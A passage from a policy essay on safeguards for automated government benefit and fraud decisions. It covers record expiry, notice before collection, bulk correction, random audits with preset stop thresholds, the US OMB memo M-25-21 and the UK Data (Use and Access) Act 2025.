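A deletion job removes expired records, perhaps once a month. As a second check, an agency can give every record an end date and set the database to return only records that have not passed it. If the deletion job fails or engineers restore an old backup, the expired records still exist, but nobody can retrieve them through the normal route.

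Derived data should take the earliest expiry date among its inputs. If a fraud flag combines a travel entry that expires in June 2027 with a payroll record that expires in 2030, the flag should expire in June 2027.

Code for America recommends something similar for paper criminal records. Its guide advises against searching archives for every sealed case because that takes too much work. When someone asks for a paper file, the clerk checks whether the electronic version is sealed before releasing the paper one.

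Read-time checks take little work, but they depend on the date being correct. They also can't reach a spreadsheet exported earlier or a model trained before the record expired. They would be most useful against accidental changes like HMRC's, when its checks went from 12 months of travel history to five years. A database that returned only trips from the past year would have blocked the longer search until somebody deliberately changed the limit.

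### Waiting before taking money

Michigan took people's tax refunds based on letters they had never read. A safer rule is that an agency may not stop a payment or collect a debt until it has confirmed that the person received the notice and the appeal period has ended. A login or a phone conversation could count as confirmation, but a sent email should not. If the agency can't reach someone, it should try another way to contact them and then have an official judge the evidence, without treating silence as an admission.

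Waiting before stopping payments costs an agency money. Suppose it suspects 1,000 claimants who each receive £100 a month, and 400 of them turn out to be ineligible. Waiting two months means paying those 400 people £80,000. Stopping payments at once means withholding £120,000 over the same period from the 600 who were entitled to it. The agency can later recover some of the £80,000 and pay back the £120,000, so the totals alone don't show which choice is better. Families who miss two payments may be unable to pay their rent in the meantime.

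Under American constitutional law, as Landau and colleagues explain, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including cost. An agency that audits its decisions can measure the risk of error, which is otherwise largely a matter of opinion.

The notice also has to be usable. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis) compares how 11 jurisdictions would treat an invented tax notice. The notice accuses a taxpayer of fraud on the basis of an algorithm and gives no other explanation, although the person's income and tax are the same as the year before. It would fail for lack of reasons in Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and probably in Britain. In Germany it could fail for lack of evidence. These are lawyers' predictions about a clear case, and a real taxpayer would still have to bring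 the challenge.

In France, according to Ferrari Zumbini, a decision is void if it fails to disclose the use of an algorithm when required. Austria lets a person halt an automated procedure and ask for a human assessment. A claimant should also be able to raise facts that the software does not consider. Landau and colleagues give the example of "medical necessity", which a patient must be able to prove with evidence outside the program's list of factors.

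### Correcting without an application

When an agency finds an error with a shared cause, it can search its log for everyone affected and correct all of their cases. To make this feasible, Code for America's advice on sealing is that the rule for who qualifies should use only electronic data the agency can access. The agency with the most complete data should draw up the list and repeat the search every month, or at least every quarter, because people who do not qualify today may qualify later.

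Software can follow a rule such as "cancel every fraud flag that rests only on a missing return flight if payroll shows continuous work in the country", but not one that depends on whether the claimant acted honestly. The first rule would still miss self-employed people, so the agency also needs a way for people to apply to have their flags cancelled.

### Getting confirmation from everyone who received the data

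The log should also list every office and company that received the flag. When the agency cancels the flag, the system sends each of them a correction and waits for a reply confirming the change. If no reply comes within a week, the system resends the correction and then alerts a member of staff.

Resending messages that fail can help a lot. The deletion of Kubiak's charge had a 73 percent chance of getting through three handovers. One retry after each failure, with the same chance of success, would raise that to 97 percent. This assumes the failures are independent, which is optimistic, since an office with broken software will probably fail twice.

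In its reply, the housing agency should confirm that it has deleted the flag, recalculated Pettifer's score and reviewed any decision that used it, not just that it received the message.

Code for America advises states to notify fewer agencies, mainly those that supply background checks. A local police department could check whether a record is sealed when someone asks for it. This saves work and suits offices that rarely use the data, but it would be a poor choice for a housing agency whose software reads the flag every night.

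### Keeping proof for redress

Deleting a false flag can destroy the evidence that it existed. An agency can instead move the flag, with the log of decisions that used it, into a separate store that caseworkers and models cannot search. Only the flagged person, a reviewer, a court or a compensation office could open it, and the system would record each access.

Officials moved files into the Dutch data vault in bulk without sorting them, and later searches missed them. Such a store needs an index by person, so that Pettifer can ask for everything about herself and get it.

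The store also needs an end date, which is harder to set. Four years may be too short, since a court approved Australia's second Robodebt settlement almost 11 years after the scheme began. The agency could set a standard period and suspend deletion when a lawsuit or public inquiry begins. A later government could still open the store to fraud investigators, so the limits on its use should be set in law, not just in agency policy.

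### Auditing a random sample

Most of the measures above help only after somebody has noticed an error. Landau and colleagues suggest watching the number and type of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw. But a low rate proves little because so few people appeal. A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on appeals.

Suppose an agency made 100,000 decisions against claimants last year. An outside auditor draws 400 of them at random, and reviewers decide each case afresh without seeing the score or the original result. They also contact the claimant, because a false travel entry looks normal on file. They find that 20 of the 400 decisions were wrong, which is 5 percent. The margin of error is

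1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points. The true rate is therefore likely to be between 2.9 and 7.1 percent, which means that roughly 2,900 to 7,100 of the 100,000 decisions were wrong. The margin would be almost the same for a million decisions, because it depends mainly on the size of the sample. Halving it would take 1,600 cases.

The audit can also show which cases to review. If self-employed people make up 40 of the 400 audited cases but 15 of the 20 errors, their error rate is about 38 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for everyone else. Reviewing only the 10,000 or so self-employed claimants would then find about three-quarters of the errors. The 38 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points, but it is clearly far higher than the rate for everyone else.

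The agency should decide before the audit what result will stop the system. Suppose it sets the threshold at 20 errors in 400.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 400 cases | Chance that the audit stops the system |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | Under 0.1% |
| 3% | 12 | About 2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 53% |
| 8% | 32 | About 99% |

This rule would almost never stop a system with a 2 percent error rate and almost always stop one with an 8 percent error rate. Between those rates, the result depends largely on chance, and a larger sample would reduce that effect.

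If the error rate in the audit reaches the threshold, the software stops making or recommending decisions against people, the agency suspends collection, and staff start deciding the old cases again, beginning with the groups that have the most errors. The threshold should depend on what is at stake. Five percent might be tolerable for a reminder letter, but it is far too high for fraud findings that lead to seized wages. Even if the software passes the audit, the agency would still have to correct every error it finds.

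Landau and colleagues likewise want every system to have an "off-ramp", a way for the agency to stop using automation. They admit that stopping is a very hard decision after an agency has spent a lot of money. That is the best argument for choosing the error rate that triggers it in advance, since managers who see a bad result first will find reasons to wait. Neither they nor Code for America, which recommends audits of record sealing, proposes a particular rate. An outside body should draw the sample and define what counts as an error, because an agency that controls either can keep the result below the threshold.

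### When a correction goes against the person

An audit of decisions in people's favour would find errors too. If it found that 3 percent of 100,000 awards were too high, correcting them all would mean taking money back from about 3,000 people, many of whom had done nothing wrong and had already spent it.

Germany's social code makes it easier to correct a wrongly refused benefit than a wrongly granted one. If an official wrongly refused a benefit, section 44 of the code's tenth book requires the agency to withdraw the refusal even after the appeal period has ended, and the person can generally claim up to four years of arrears. If the official wrongly granted a continuing benefit, section 45 normally gives the agency two years to withdraw the award, and it protects people who relied on the award in good faith, but not those who deceived the agency. American Social Security rules are less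 generous, since the ordinary limits of 12 months and four years for reopening a decision apply to both kinds of error.

The German approach seems better suited to automated systems. The need for settled decisions is a good reason to stop the state from reopening an award years later, but a much weaker reason for leaving a wrong refusal in place. Evidence gets worse with age and agencies have to budget, so some limit on arrears is fair. But an agency should be willing to check a record for as long as it can use that record against someone.

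An exception for fraud is only as reliable as the fraud findings. Michigan reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings it reviewed, so an agency allowed to reopen any case on suspicion of fraud could have reopened tens of thousands of cases on false grounds. The exception should apply only after a person has examined the evidence of intent.

Agencies can program their software so that a recalculation in the person's favour takes effect at once. An unfavourable one goes to an official, changes only future payments unless there was fraud, and follows the same notice and waiting rules as any other cut. Without this safeguard, one new batch of tax records might produce thousands of bills overnight. Landau and colleagues apply a similar principle to pilots, where nobody whose case is used as a test should end up worse off than under the old system.

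Sometimes a correction for one person harms another. If the housing agency gave a flat to the next family on the list because of Pettifer's false score, evicting that family would create a second victim. The agency could offer Pettifer the next suitable flat instead.

### What American federal agencies must do

The main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims or detect fraud in government services is high-impact, but an agency can document why a particular use is not.

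Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. They must also give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that did not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and small pilots are exempt.

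The duty to stop using a system is the strongest part of the policy, but it depends on whether the agency has followed the listed practices. OMB sets no error rate above which an agency must stop. The practices do not include telling people that AI helped decide their case, or reviewing old decisions after switching a system off. The policy does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would exclude a program like MiDAS even if a federal agency ran it.

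Compliance has been uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and reported its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the new compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published updates. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security still fell short of the administration's minimal transparency standards.

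Agencies can also avoid the requirements by classifying a use as not high-impact. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and called 12 percent of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They decided another 110 uses were not high-impact even though OMB presumes they are. Counting those would have raised the share to about 15 percent. Many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at Brookings, considers that test extremely narrow, and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the process at all.

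Friedler's test would fit the evidence better, since a score can decide a case even when an official signs the decision. But it would also cover trivial uses, such as a program that sorts incoming post. Some of the agencies' decisions may be reasonable, such as the Energy Department's relabelling of two general office assistants. Personnel officials have since taken a similar line on recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that they think AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category.

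### What British law requires

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. The old rule generally banned important decisions made by software alone. The new one allows them if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

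These safeguards apply only when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Before Parliament passed the Act, delli Santi's *Briefing* (2025) for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, recommended extending them to partly automated decisions, but Parliament did not do so. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026, according to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

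People who know about a decision still have to contest it themselves, so the system remains petition-based. Section 80 does not require public bodies to count how many people contest decisions or how many succeed, which will make it hard to measure any gap between those who could contest a decision and those who do.

The Act contains one example of correction without an application. Law enforcement authorities can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Lawmakers accepted that people who do not know about a decision cannot challenge it. The same reasoning would apply to a claimant who never opened the decision letter.

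### Cost, new errors and tired officials

Deciding cases again is the most expensive measure. If each case takes half an hour, the audit of 400 takes 200 hours, while a review of all 100,000 takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 officials working for a year. That is small compared with the Dutch recovery, but the comparison makes prevention look better than it is, because agencies that never have a scandal also pay for logs and audits. If the measures cost £1 million a year and a scandal would cost £500 million, the measures must reduce the chance of a scandal by at least 0.2 percentage points a year to pay for themselves. That seems plausible for a large benefits programme but doubtful for a small licensing office.

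Making challenges easier could also overwhelm an agency, especially now that AI can write them. Landau and colleagues call for research on this risk, which they call "out-of-control" contestability. Sorting challenges by cause would help. If 5,000 people dispute the same averaging rule, the agency can examine the rule once and correct any resulting errors for everyone affected, including people who did not file a challenge.

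A program that corrects records can make mistakes on a large scale. An agency can limit the damage by first running the program without changing any records, checking a sample of the proposed corrections, and releasing them in stages. If reviewers check 300 proposed corrections and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, because a program that was wrong 1 percent of the time would get 300 in a row right only about 5 percent of the time. But even a 0.5 percent error rate would affect 500 people in a batch of 100,000. The log should therefore keep the old values so that staff can undo corrections too. Landau and colleagues recommend testing any significant change to a system on real cases before release, and correction programs should be tested the same way.

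Human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Michigan's investigators were wrong in 44 percent of the cases they handled, and agencies may have fewer reviewers in future. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI tools in general and wanted strict limits on what they could do unsupervised. At the same event, a US Customs and Border Protection official favoured keeping humans involved.

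An official who has to approve 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, hardly enough to question a score. It would probably be better to give the same official 20 cases, some chosen at random and others because the claimant has sent new evidence, with time to phone each claimant. Ferrari Zumbini describes a similar approach in Britain, where public bodies need not check every mass decision but should have quality control, sampling or a human appeal.

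An agency can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could slip 50 invented cases with obvious errors into their normal work, making sure no real person receives a decision from them. If reviewers catch only ten, they would probably catch about 1,000 of 5,000 real mistakes.
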